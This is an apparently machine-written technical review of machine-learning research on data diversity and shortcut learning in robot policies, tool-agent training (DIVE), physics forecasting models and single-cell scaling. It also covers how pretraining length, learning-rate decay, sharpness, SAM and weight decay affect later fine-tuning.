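Robot developers also have to choose which kinds of variation to add to their training data. Each example takes more work to collect than a photograph or a web page, because somebody usually has to demonstrate the task on a real machine. A robot policy is a model that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. To train policies for many tasks, developers pool demonstrations from many laboratories. The largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds more than a million demonstrations.

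Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, attribute much of these policies' poor performance in new conditions to the structure of that collection. In a simulator, they told three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of its datasets. All three instead tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from another of its datasets.

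The researchers analysed 27 of the components. To measure the variety within a dataset, they used pretrained vision networks to turn the first camera image of each demonstration into a list of numbers, scaled to length 1. They then calculated

diversity = 1 / average of exp(−t‖u − v‖²),

where u and v are two images from the dataset and t sets how close they must be to count as similar. The score is 1 if all the images are identical and rises as they spread out. Their measure of fragmentation, which they call disparity, uses the same formula with u and v from different components.

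The components were far less varied than ordinary image collections. Even DROID, a recent dataset designed for variety, scored several orders of magnitude lower, though the exponential in the score's formula exaggerates such differences. At the researchers' setting of t = 20, adding 0.23 to every squared distance would multiply the score by about 100. The components also overlapped very little. Nearly all of them show tabletops, so their images were never extremely different, but close matches between components were rare. Only 165 of 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one component.

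### How pooled datasets create a shortcut

Suppose one laboratory films only task A, from the left, and another films only task B, from the right. A policy trained on both sets can tell which task to perform from the camera angle alone. Xing and colleagues measure such a link by

2·I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)).

Here u stands for what matters to the task, such as the object and the instruction, and v for what does not, such as the viewpoint. H is entropy, the amount of variation in bits, and I(u, v) is mutual information, the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other. The measure is 0 if the factors are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common, in each of which u and v are independent, it equals

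4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within the two datasets. With one task and one viewpoint in each, C is 0 and the measure is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the measure falls to one third.

The derivation also reveals a limit. However large C is, I(u, v) stays at exactly one bit, because the viewpoint still reveals which dataset a demonstration came from. More variety inside each dataset makes that bit a smaller part of the total but does not remove it. Removing it takes overlap. For datasets that share some tasks or viewpoints, Xing and colleagues give the upper bound

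(4 − S) / (C + 4 − S),

where S adds up the probabilities of the shared values in both datasets and runs from 0 (no overlap) to 4 (complete overlap).

This bound holds if the shared values are equally common in both datasets, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose one laboratory performs task A in 90% of its demonstrations and, regardless of the task, films 90% of its demonstrations from the left, while the other laboratory does each 10% of the time. Both tasks and both viewpoints occur in both datasets, so the bound is zero, yet 82% of the pooled demonstrations of task A are filmed from the left. Waterbirds had the same weakness, since both kinds of bird appeared on both backgrounds but in very unequal proportions.

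The instruction predicts the task at least as well as the viewpoint does, so the correlation between viewpoint and task doesn't by itself explain why a policy would follow the viewpoint. Xing and colleagues suggest that the policy follows whichever differs more between datasets. In a linear model that starts with zero weights, the first gradient on a factor is proportional to the distance between the datasets in that factor. The components of Open X-Embodiment differ more in their images than in their instructions, which would make such a model learn visual cues faster at first. Real policies are not linear, so this is only a plausible explanation of why they neglect language.

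### Testing robots with swapped viewpoints and objects

The researchers ran controlled tests in LIBERO, a simulator, where a robot arm had to move a bowl from various starting positions to a plate. They built pairs of datasets that matched one range of camera angles with one set of bowl positions and another range with another set, then tested three policies with the pairings swapped. The policies were Diffusion Policy, which takes no instructions; MiniVLA, a small vision-language model; and π0, a larger model with extensive pretraining on robot data.

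Every policy failed completely on the swapped pairings when the datasets had little internal variety or were far apart. Success rose above zero when the researchers widened each range of angles or moved the two ranges closer together. Adding bowl positions also helped every policy except Diffusion Policy. π0 learned the shortcut despite its pretraining. The researchers chose angles around the point where behaviour changed, so the results show the direction of the effect better than its usual size.

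The angle experiments are better evidence for variety than the bowl experiments, because each task had 200 demonstrations no matter how wide the range of angles was. Going from one bowl position to five also multiplied the number of demonstrations by five.

More variety can also hurt performance. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, MiniVLA's success on unfamiliar pairings of task and viewpoint dropped to zero. The new viewpoints had split two datasets into ten, each with its own cue. Kempf's CLIP models had a similar problem when the sketches in their training data covered only a few classes.

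The researchers repeated the swap with a real arm. They fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, all from one camera, and 20 of moving a snack bag, all from another. Both bags were on the table every time. In the tests, the researchers swapped the cameras and ran ten trials per condition. Reviewers scored the videos 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for unclear behaviour and 0 for an attempt to follow the instruction, even if it failed.

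| Training data for π0 | Average shortcut score | Success with swapped cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, each from one camera | 0.60 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third task from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| The same two tasks, plus artificial views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The third task, which Xing and colleagues call a bridge, left each of the two original tasks tied to its own camera. It probably worked because each camera now showed two tasks, which the model could tell apart only by the instruction. No run added an equal number of demonstrations of the old tasks instead, but with those the camera would still have predicted the task perfectly. The artificial views came from an image-generating model and required no new demonstrations, so their benefit must come from breaking the link between task and camera.

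Swapping objects between images also helped. In another test on the arm, the training data showed a banana from the left on a yellow tablecloth and a watermelon from the right on a bare table. The researchers cut out the fruits, filled in the background and put each fruit in the other's scene. This lowered the shortcut score in unfamiliar combinations from 0.8 to 0.25. In a simulator with scenes from two components of Open X-Embodiment, the same method lowered the score only from 1.0 to 0.68. The researchers have not tried these methods on all of Open X-Embodiment or identified which cues the policies trained on it use.

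### More domains or more tasks for tool-using agents

Language-model agents call software tools such as search engines, databases and code interpreters, and they often have to use tools that were absent from their training. *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing them for this: training on more kinds of tools and training on more tasks with the same tools.

DIVE produces such tasks automatically. A model first runs real tools on a topic, such as a particular drug, and then writes a question whose answer lies in the results, so every task comes with a checkable answer and tools that can find it. The model repeats this cycle three times to make the question harder. Many earlier methods had a model write the question first and then checked whether the tools could answer it. DIVE's 373 tools cover finance, medicine, biology and academic publishing, plus general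 search, browsing and code. A larger model then solved the tasks, and its correct solutions served as training examples for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

One arm of the main comparison stayed at 12,000 examples and widened their coverage from finance alone (174 tools) to all four domains (373 tools). The other grew from 12,000 to 48,000 examples, all of them web-research tasks with two tools, search and browse. The table gives success rates in percent. FinSearchComp has two parts, and the averages are simple means of the ten scores.

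| Test | Before fine-tuning | Finance, 12,000 | Four domains, 12,000 | Web research, 12,000 | Web research, 48,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general research) | 22.4 | 32.0 | 50.5 | 38.1 | 47.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6.4 | 8.5 | 13.4 | 11.8 | 12.6 |
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 1.3 | 6.5 | 12.2 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| Xbench-DeepSearch | 24.0 | 31.2 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| FinSearchComp T2 (financial search) | 28.6 | 57.1 | 62.0 | 55.1 | 51.3 |
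| FinSearchComp T3 | 7.1 | 19.0 | 29.8 | 15.6 | 14.3 |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 2.0 | 14.0 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| MedAgentBench (hospital records) | 38.4 | 38.8 | 47.6 | 22.9 | 29.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 10.8 | 10.9 | 12.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Toolathlon (many applications) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average | 14.2 | 21.9 | 29.9 | 21.5 | 22.7 |

Widening the coverage raised every score. Quadrupling the web-research data added about one point on average but lowered the scores on the Finance Agent Benchmark, SWE-bench and both parts of FinSearchComp. The model trained on 48,000 web-research examples did worse on MedAgentBench, SWE-bench and Toolathlon than it had before fine-tuning. The four-domain model used a quarter as many examples and matched or beat it on every test.

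Narrow practice may have transferred badly because its training data contained less varied tool use. Chen and colleagues counted 1,231 different sequences of tool calls in 48,000 web-research examples and 25,084 in the same number of DIVE examples. The web-research tasks consisted almost entirely of looking things up, while many DIVE tasks also required calculation or other processing. Working with hospital records and repairing software require steps beyond searching and browsing.

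The declines with more data are weaker evidence than they look. All these runs lasted 300 optimiser steps. If they used the batch size of 64 reported for the main model, each run processed 19,200 examples, which is only 40% of the largest dataset. The runs with 24,000, 36,000 and 48,000 examples would then have trained on the same number of distinct examples, yet the score on FinSearchComp T2 fell from 60.1 to 57.6 to 51.3. Chance variation between runs would explain that decline better than dataset size. GAIA, BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam also differ less from DIVE's training data than the other tests do, because DIVE modelled the form of its questions partly on theirs.

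The two arms also started from different data, which makes them hard to compare fairly. A second experiment avoids this problem by adding only finance data. Going from 12,000 to 48,000 finance examples raised all ten scores and lifted the average from 21.9 to 27.0. Widening to four domains without adding examples had lifted the average to 29.9, and doing both lifted it to 31.8. Within DIVE, then, adding finance tasks brought more than half the gain of widening coverage, and adding examples helped little once coverage was wide. The extra finance tasks also added some variety, since each came with its own random selection from the 174 tools.

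Nguyen and colleagues found that CLIP models trained on a mix of image sources were less robust than models trained on the best single source and more robust than those trained on the worst. In DIVE, mixing domains beat every single domain. Training on 12,000 examples from all four domains gave an average score of about 26.4 across six groups of tests, compared with 20.2 to 22.6 for 12,000 examples from one domain. The two results don't contradict each other, because Nguyen and colleagues compared robustness at equal ordinary accuracy, while DIVE compared plain scores. The list of available tools also shows an agent what kind of task it faces, which may let one model learn several domains without a compromise between them.

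### What reinforcement learning added

After fine-tuning the models on worked solutions, Chen and colleagues trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for correct answers. They did this for every combination of the four domains. The average score across the same six groups rose from 21.3 to 25.9 for models trained on one domain, and from 29.1 to 34.8 for the model trained on all four. The gap between them grew from 7.8 to 8.9 points.

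Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies the benefit of diversity, but their results support this only loosely. The average gain was 4.6 points with one domain, 3.5 with two, 4.4 with three and 5.6 with four, and finance alone gained 6.5. The amount of data also grew with the number of domains, from 12,000 to 48,000 worked solutions and from 800 to 3,200 reinforcement-learning tasks, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of diversity from the effect of more data. It does show that reinforcement learning did not close the gap.

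### Physics models and the hardest shifts

Richer data helped less with models that forecast physical systems. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five model designs on eight kinds of simulated dynamics, including waves, turbulent flow and chemical reactions. Each model saw five frames of a simulation and predicted the next ten. The simulations varied in the complexity of the starting state and the time between frames, with five levels of each. The models were trained on three of the 25 combinations: simple states with slow change, medium states with medium change, and complex states with fast change.

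They prepared three training mixtures of equal total size from these combinations. One favoured the simple cases, one was balanced, and one favoured the complex cases. They measured the prediction error relative to the size of the true signal, and also

ShiftDamage = error under the shift / average error on the trained combinations,

calculated separately for each model and each kind of dynamics. A value of 1 means that the shift did no damage.

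| Test conditions | Error, simple mixture | Error, complex mixture | ShiftDamage, simple mixture | ShiftDamage, complex mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained combinations | 0.240 | 0.224 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New combinations of familiar levels | 0.298 | 0.283 | 2.46 | 2.77 |
| Starting states outside the trained range | 0.304 | 0.288 | 2.40 | 2.66 |
| Time steps outside the trained range | 0.436 | 0.424 | 4.33 | 4.98 |
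| Both outside the range | 0.429 | 0.416 | 4.36 | 4.96 |

The complex mixture lowered the error in all conditions, but by about 7% on the trained combinations and only 3% on unfamiliar time steps, so the relative gap between these two conditions widened. For a user who wants the best forecast, the complex mixture is still a better choice than the simple one.

ShiftDamage can also make the typical gap look larger than it is. The average error on unfamiliar time steps was less than twice that on the trained combinations, but the average of the separate ratios was between 4 and 5, because cases with a tiny error in familiar conditions produce very large ratios that dominate the average. With the balanced mixture, the median ratio for unfamiliar time steps was 1.9.

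These mixtures changed only the proportions of examples within the trained range of time steps, so the experiment cannot show whether adding time steps outside that range would have closed the gap. Harder examples from within the range did not close it. Compared with the balanced mixture, the complex one cut the error by 9.5% for complex states with fast change and raised it by 7.6% for simple states with slow change.

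Neither pretraining nor increasing model size consistently improved results. Pretrained medium-sized models did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch on the same mixture in 37.5% of the pairings of design and dynamics, and pretraining raised the error by 2.3% on average. The largest pretrained version was the best of three sizes in 23 of 40 pairings, but larger versions did worse than the smallest in a quarter of the comparisons between them.

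### Plateaus at a fixed model size

An experiment that adds data without enlarging the model can make data look less useful than they are. Sharipov, Mukhtarov and Molybog (2026), in *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation*, raise this objection in biology, where models learn from measurements of gene activity in individual cells. They describe a model's loss by a standard formula,

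L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D the amount of training data and E the lowest attainable loss. As D grows with N fixed, the last term shrinks towards zero and the loss levels off at E + A/N^α. The plateau then reflects the size of the model, and a larger model could still profit from more data.

The researchers trained models with 1.3 to 84 million parameters on 38 to 362 million cells, varying model size and the number of cells independently and keeping the mix of cell types fixed. The formula fitted well, with E = 2.90, α = 0.81 and β = 0.57, and predicted four further runs to within 0.5%. According to the fit, going from 38 to 362 million cells lowers the smallest model's loss from about 3.33 to 3.18, but more data could never lower it below about 3.13. For the largest model, that limit is about 2.91.

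Sharipov and colleagues criticize three studies that found little benefit from training on more cells and blamed a lack of diversity. They say that one, by DenAdel and colleagues, increased the amount of data but barely varied model size. Their objection applies less to another, by Dibaeinia and colleagues, which found that models predicted a treatment's effect on cells better when the training data showed the treatment in more contexts, even with the same number of cells.

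Sharipov and colleagues limit their claim to pretraining loss and accept that a lack of diversity may still limit performance on practical tasks. One of their own measurements gives some support for this. At every model size and amount of data, the loss on cells from a separate benchmark fell during the first few hundred steps and then rose for the rest of training, while the ordinary validation loss kept falling. They suspect that as the model increasingly fitted the broad mix of tissues in its corpus, it fitted the benchmark's narrower selection less well.

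Among the experiments on agents, the objection applies most directly to DIVE's finance runs. Their average rose by 3.1 points with the first 12,000 extra examples and by only 0.7 with the last, which Chen and colleagues interpret as saturation. All these runs used an 8-billion-parameter model and the same 300 steps, so a larger model or longer training might have gained more from the extra tasks. The same doubt applies to the flat web-research scores. But the objection doesn't explain the advantage of wider coverage, because the same 8-billion-parameter model scored higher with fewer, more varied examples. It also can't explain scores that fell, since under the formula scores can level off but not decline.

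The objection hardly affects the robot experiments, which compared arrangements of the data instead of looking for a plateau. It does weaken the claim in that study's introduction that a million demonstrations rule out a shortage of data. It doesn't affect the comparison of physics mixtures, which were equal in size. But the formula also implies that the gains from larger models level off if the training set does not grow. That could explain why some of the bigger physics models gained little, though not why others got worse.

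## OLMo and SmolLM: how long pretraining and learning-rate decay affect later training

Sharipov and colleagues' loss formula, under which more data never hurts, describes a model right after pretraining. But developers nearly always train a language model further before releasing it. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining can make a model worse after that further training.

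Springer and colleagues worked with OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model with released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. The last checkpoint had trained on 3 trillion tokens, or about 3,000 per parameter. About 20 per parameter is a common guideline for making the best use of a fixed training compute budget, but developers often go far beyond it because small models are cheaper to run. The researchers gave each checkpoint the same instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers, but chose the learning rate that gave each one the best instruction following. They averaged results over three runs.

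Before instruction tuning, the checkpoints improved steadily on every benchmark. After tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and by about 2% on the science questions in ARC. Overall, it matched a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pretraining brought no benefit to the final model. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, although the losses were small.

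The damage depended on the task and the model. When OLMo-1B was fine-tuned to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept raising its scores on those questions, but it also made the model lose more of its general abilities. On PIQA, later checkpoints ended up worse than earlier ones. OLMo-7B showed no decline at up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is about 430 tokens per parameter, and the decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500. If this ratio is what matters, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach the same point after about 17 trillion tokens.

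The OLMo checkpoints are also flawed as evidence because they all came from one run in which the learning rate fell over time. Later checkpoints had been trained on more tokens and also had a lower learning rate, so comparing checkpoints doesn't separate the two effects.

### Noise, fixed learning rates and the inflection point

To remove this confounder, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models from scratch, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text from C4. Every run had its own schedule and ended at a learning rate of zero. They then changed the finished weights θ in the simplest possible way, by adding random noise:

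θ̃ = θ + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, γ²Σ).

Here γ sets the strength of the noise, and Σ is the covariance of the weights before training, which adjusts the noise to each part of the network. The researchers measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on C4.

Noise of a given strength raised perplexity more in models pretrained on more tokens, which Springer and colleagues call progressive sensitivity. Longer pretraining also lowered perplexity before the noise was added. This improvement exceeded the extra damage from noise only up to a certain token budget, so perplexity after the noise first fell and then rose as the budget grew. The budget at which it starts to rise is the inflection point, which was smaller when the noise was stronger.

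A simplified theory shows how such a point can arise. A two-layer linear network of width d learns the features of its task one by one, starting with the strongest. Let σ_n be the strength of the n-th feature. In the idealised case, learning that feature changes the expected loss after noise by

(2dγ² − σ_n) · σ_n.

The term −σ_n² is the reduction in loss from learning the feature. The term 2dγ²σ_n is the added loss that arises because the weights that now carry the feature amplify the noise. If 2dγ² is 0.1, learning a feature of strength 0.5 lowers the loss after noise by 0.2, but learning one of strength 0.05 raises it by 0.0025. Since the model learns strong features first, a long enough run eventually adds only features that raise the loss after noise.

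Fine-tuning had a similar effect to adding random noise to the weights. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the small models on six datasets, including school mathematics, Python code and movie reviews. At any fixed learning rate, the longer a model had been pretrained, the more fine-tuning raised its perplexity on C4. With higher learning rates, the inflection point came earlier in pretraining. At high enough learning rates, the models pretrained longest also did worse on the fine-tuning task itself.

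### What a lower learning rate recovers

A developer would tune the learning rate, so the researchers next chose the rate that gave each small model the best result on the fine-tuning task. This removed some of the damage. Very long pretraining now reduced task performance on only two of the six fine-tuning datasets, TREC (sorting questions by type) and RTE (judging whether one sentence implies another). Perplexity on C4 still eventually rose for models fine-tuned on four of the six datasets (RTE, the mathematics, the code and the movie reviews).

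Tuning the learning rate is enough to prevent decline only if the best rate falls quickly as pretraining gets longer. The smaller updates then make up for the model's greater sensitivity, and both the new task and the old abilities keep improving. If the best rate falls slowly, the new task may improve while the old abilities decline. If it stays the same, both decline. A developer can delay the inflection point by choosing a learning rate below the best one, but the model then learns less of the new task.

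### Sharpness and the edge of stability

Springer and colleagues showed that sensitivity grows but did not establish why. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes this growth to the model's sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss around the current weights in the direction where it bends most. Sharpness equals λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights.

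The learning rate limits how sharp a solution can be. Take a single weight θ with the loss ½hθ², where h is the curvature. The gradient is hθ, so one step with learning rate η gives

θ_new = (1 − ηh) · θ.

The weight approaches the minimum only if the factor 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, which requires h < 2/η. With η = 0.1, h must be below 20. If h is 30, the factor is −2, so a weight that starts at 1 jumps to −2, then to 4, and leaves the valley. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 makes the factor 0.7, and the same weight settles into the valley.

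A real network's loss has many valleys, some sharper than others, and training tends to drift towards the sharper ones until its steps become unstable. Jeremy Cohen and others described this in 2021 as the edge of stability, where the sharpness λ_max stays close to 2/η. Lowering the learning rate η raises that limit, so training can continue drifting into sharper valleys.

Later training then does more damage, because fine-tuning that moves the weight by Δ from the minimum raises the original loss by ½hΔ². The invented example below compares a model that finished pretraining at a constant learning rate with one whose learning rate decayed to a tenth of that. Both have reached their ceiling, and decay has lowered the second model's loss by 0.1.

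| Invented model | No decay | With decay |
|---|---|---|
| Final learning rate η | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Curvature h = 2/η | 20 | 200 |
| Loss after pretraining | 2.50 | 2.40 |
| Loss after a change of 0.02 | 2.504 | 2.44 |
| Loss after a change of 0.1 | 2.60 | 3.40 |

The decayed model performs better before fine-tuning and after a small change, but much worse after a large one. The two models perform equally at a change of about 0.033. This would explain why a low fine-tuning learning rate protects a model, and why a low rate becomes more necessary as sharpness grows.

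With billions of weights, the direction of the change matters as well as its size. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the rise in the pretraining loss by

½ ‖Δ‖² κ,

where ‖Δ‖ is the distance that the weights move and κ is the curvature in that direction. Since κ can never exceed λ_max, sharpness puts a ceiling on the damage without determining it. The edge of stability itself is also less certain for language models than for simple gradient descent. Developers train them on small batches, usually read each text once, and use optimisers that adjust the step for every weight.

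### Before and after the decay phase

Rofin and colleagues first instruction-tuned four one-billion-parameter models (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) at several learning rates and compared runs that had reached the same training loss. Runs with higher learning rates had lost more accuracy on six general benchmarks, and their internal representations had rotated further from those of the original model.

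Measurements along single updates suggest why. Doubling the length of a step roughly doubled the rotation but less than doubled the reduction in loss, because the loss curve flattens and eventually turns upwards. Large steps therefore change the model more for the same progress on the new task. Starting from a later, sharper checkpoint at the same learning rate had the same effect as a higher learning rate.

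Next they followed sharpness through the pretraining of five models. Computing λ_max for billions of weights is impractical, so they estimated it by adding a little noise to the weights and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. On a 14-million-parameter model, small enough for an exact calculation, the estimate closely tracked the true value. The most informative cases were SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers had used a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and falls only at the end. Estimated sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the decay began.

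Forgetting followed the same pattern. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned successive SmolLM3 checkpoints for 500 steps each at fixed learning rates. At the higher rates, the drop in general accuracy after fine-tuning suddenly grew once the pretraining learning rate had started to fall. The timing suggests that the decay contributed, but these are observations of finished runs, and developers often change the data mixture towards the end of pretraining too, which could also explain the difference.

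Rofin and colleagues therefore tried to produce the effect themselves by training two copies of a SmolLM3 checkpoint from step 3.8 million for another 2,000 steps. One copy kept a constant learning rate, while the other's fell to zero over the last 1,000 steps. They expected sharpness to rise in the second copy, but it changed similarly in both and if anything fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short, or that switching to different training data disturbed it. Either is possible, and the run had already taken more than 50 hours on four GPUs. But this was their only direct test of whether decay causes sharpness, and it did not support their hypothesis. They concede that they can't claim causality.

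### Pretraining without decay

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) provide better causal evidence in *Pre-Training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, because they pretrained whole models under different learning-rate schedules. They trained Llama-style models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. After warm-up, the learning rate either stayed constant or fell to a tenth of its maximum or to zero, along one of three common curves. They then instruction-tuned every model at many learning rates and kept the best result for each. In further experiments, they added a mid-training stage or pretrained on 2 trillion tokens.

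The table shows how many points the model without decay scored above or below the best model with decay. The best model with decay sometimes differed between the two columns, and the benchmarks used before fine-tuning differed from those used after it.

| Model and training | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B with mid-training | −0.1 | +0.8 |
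| 8B with mid-training | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The gains are small, and 0.3 points would mean little by itself, but the ranking reversed in all six settings. Two 8-billion-parameter models, both pretrained at a constant learning rate, differed only in mid-training, the last stage before fine-tuning. The one whose learning rate fell to zero during mid-training scored 2.1 points higher at the end of that stage but 2.5 points lower after instruction tuning.

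Yano and colleagues measured sharpness by the sum of all the Hessian's eigenvalues, which reflects average rather than maximum curvature. In the 1-billion-parameter models, this sum was two to three times as high with decay as without. Because they varied the schedule itself, the result supports the claim that decay increases sharpness, which the SmolLM3 test had failed to confirm. Sharper models also tended to score lower after instruction tuning, with a correlation of −0.71, though across only a handful of models.

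Learning-rate decay may explain all of the effect of overtraining, though Springer's small models seem at first to suggest otherwise. They all ended at a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were more sensitive. The difference may still come from decay, because their schedules stretched with the length of the run. A model trained on eight times as many tokens also spent eight times as many steps at each low learning rate, which gave it longer to drift into sharp regions. SmolLM3's sharpness stayed flat while its learning rate was constant, which fits this explanation. A direct test would be to train models for short and long runs at a constant learning rate, then fine-tune them all and compare the results.

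### Training for flatness

Giving up decay costs some quality before fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues tried to limit sharpness directly with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method from 2021. Ordinary training looks for weights with a low loss. SAM looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

minimise over θ the maximum, over all changes ε no longer than ρ, of L(θ + ε).

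The algorithm takes a trial step from the current weights toward higher loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Each update needs two gradient calculations, so training takes about twice as much compute.

The researchers pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned them on five datasets at many learning rates. They measured forgetting as the rise in pretraining loss and compared it between models that had learned the new task equally well. In the 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens, learning to write code raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 after ordinary pretraining with AdamW and by 0.1 after pretraining with SAM. The gap widened with the number of pretraining tokens.

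Watts and colleagues compared checkpoints with the same pretraining loss to check whether SAM helped merely by slowing training down, as stopping early would. The SAM models still forgot less. Curvature in the direction of fine-tuning was also lower after SAM, and they attribute the benefit to this rather than to smaller changes in the weights. Their quadratic formula usually overestimated the damage, and the overestimate grew with longer pretraining, so the formula works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction.

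Two changes that take less compute also reduced forgetting: raising the peak learning rate during pretraining and shortening the decay phase. Higher peak rates helped even beyond the value that gave the lowest pretraining loss. Spending 20% of training on decay gave the best model before fine-tuning, but 5%, the shortest phase tested, gave the best balance between learning and forgetting.

Since the decay phase seemed to matter most, they also tried using SAM only there, for the last 10% of training. This kept much of the benefit and raised compute by about 10% instead of 100%. They then tested SAM on a larger model, OLMo-2-1B, which had been pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. They mid-trained one copy on 50 billion tokens with the developers' original recipe and another with SAM. The SAM model did very slightly worse, averaging 42.9 points on the same benchmarks, compared with 43.2 for the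 original recipe.

However, the SAM model lost 31% less on these benchmarks after further fine-tuning on mathematics problems from MetaMath, 22% less after fine-tuning on another mathematics collection, and 35% less after fine-tuning on Tülu-3, a set of instructions. The paper is inconsistent about the fourth dataset, the music texts of MusicPile, reporting an improvement in its results section but none in its conclusion.

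Flatness also protected the models during quantisation, which involves no further training. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, here 4 instead of 16, to save memory. The rounding shifts the weights slightly, much as noise does. The SAM version of OLMo-2-1B lost 40% less benchmark performance from quantisation than the ordinary version. In the 60-million-parameter models, quantisation did more damage after longer pretraining, and with the largest token budgets SAM cut this damage by a factor of two to three. Developers can fine-tune a sharp model with a lower learning rate to limit the damage, but they have no similar way to reduce the rounding if they need 4-bit weights.

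### Higher weight decay

Despite its name, weight decay has nothing to do with lowering the learning rate. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, by subtracting

η · λ · θ,

where λ is a constant that developers usually set to 0.1. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, tested other values in Llama-2 models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters and in OLMo-2-1B. They fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks, most of them tests of reasoning or common sense.

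With 20 pretraining tokens per parameter, a weight decay of 1.0 gave every model its best average on the six reasoning tasks. With 140 tokens per parameter, which the researchers tried only on OLMo-2-1B, the best value was 0.3. As in earlier examples, the model with the lowest pretraining loss did worst after fine-tuning. At 140 tokens per parameter, the pretraining loss was 2.609 with the usual weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0. Higher weight decay kept its advantage after fine-tuning when the researchers varied the learning rates and the batch size.

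This supports the general point that the best pretrained model need not be the best starting point. It is not evidence for the sharpness theory, because Han and colleagues measured how well a model learned a new task, not how much it forgot or how sharp it was. They offer three other explanations for the benefit of higher weight decay: linear classifiers could read the topic or mood of a text more accurately from the model's internal representations, some of the model's attention matrices became simpler, and the model overfitted its pretraining text less.

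### A test that found no use for flatness

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested whether flatness helps a developer choose among versions of a model fine-tuned with different settings. Developers usually choose the version with the lowest validation loss. The researchers, who work at the AI company Baseten, scored 220 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on four customers' tasks. They estimated flatness from the size of each model's gradients, a substitute for the average curvature.

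Validation loss ranked the versions fairly well. Its rank correlation with quality on the customer's task ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, depending on the model and the fine-tuning method. Sharpness correlated more weakly with quality in every group, and in one group the correlation had the opposite sign. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that flatness does not reliably rank models with the same loss. But when they compared pairs of runs whose losses differed by less than 0.01, the flatter model did better on the task in 57% to 77% of cases, which complicates that conclusion a little.

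These results count against using flatness as a general measure of quality. They are weak evidence about overtraining, because the researchers measured the flatness of the fine-tuned model, not the pretrained one, and scored it on the task it had just learned, while Springer and Watts were mainly concerned with what a model forgets. O'Neill and colleagues did find a link between flatness and performance outside the new task. They tested eight models, trained with AdamW or Muon, on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows explicit instructions. The flatter models generally scored higher, with a rank correlation of −0.71 between sharpness and score. But eight models is a small sample, and others can't easily repeat the test because the customers' data are private.

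The study also found that in fine-tuning itself, a decaying learning rate beat a constant one in all six comparisons at the recommended setting. This doesn't contradict Yano's results, because a sharp solution does harm only if the weights change afterwards, and fine-tuning is often the last stage.

### Why tests of the pretrained model miss the difference

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that optimiser settings, including the learning-rate schedule, hardly affected the relation between a language model's validation loss and its loss on tasks. This is compatible with the results on sharpness because Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured both losses right after pretraining, before any further change to the weights. Curvature matters only once the weights change, so two models can have the same loss on every text and differ only in how they respond to such changes. The two versions of OLMo-2-1B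 came close to this, with benchmark averages 0.3 points apart before fine-tuning and clearly different losses after it.

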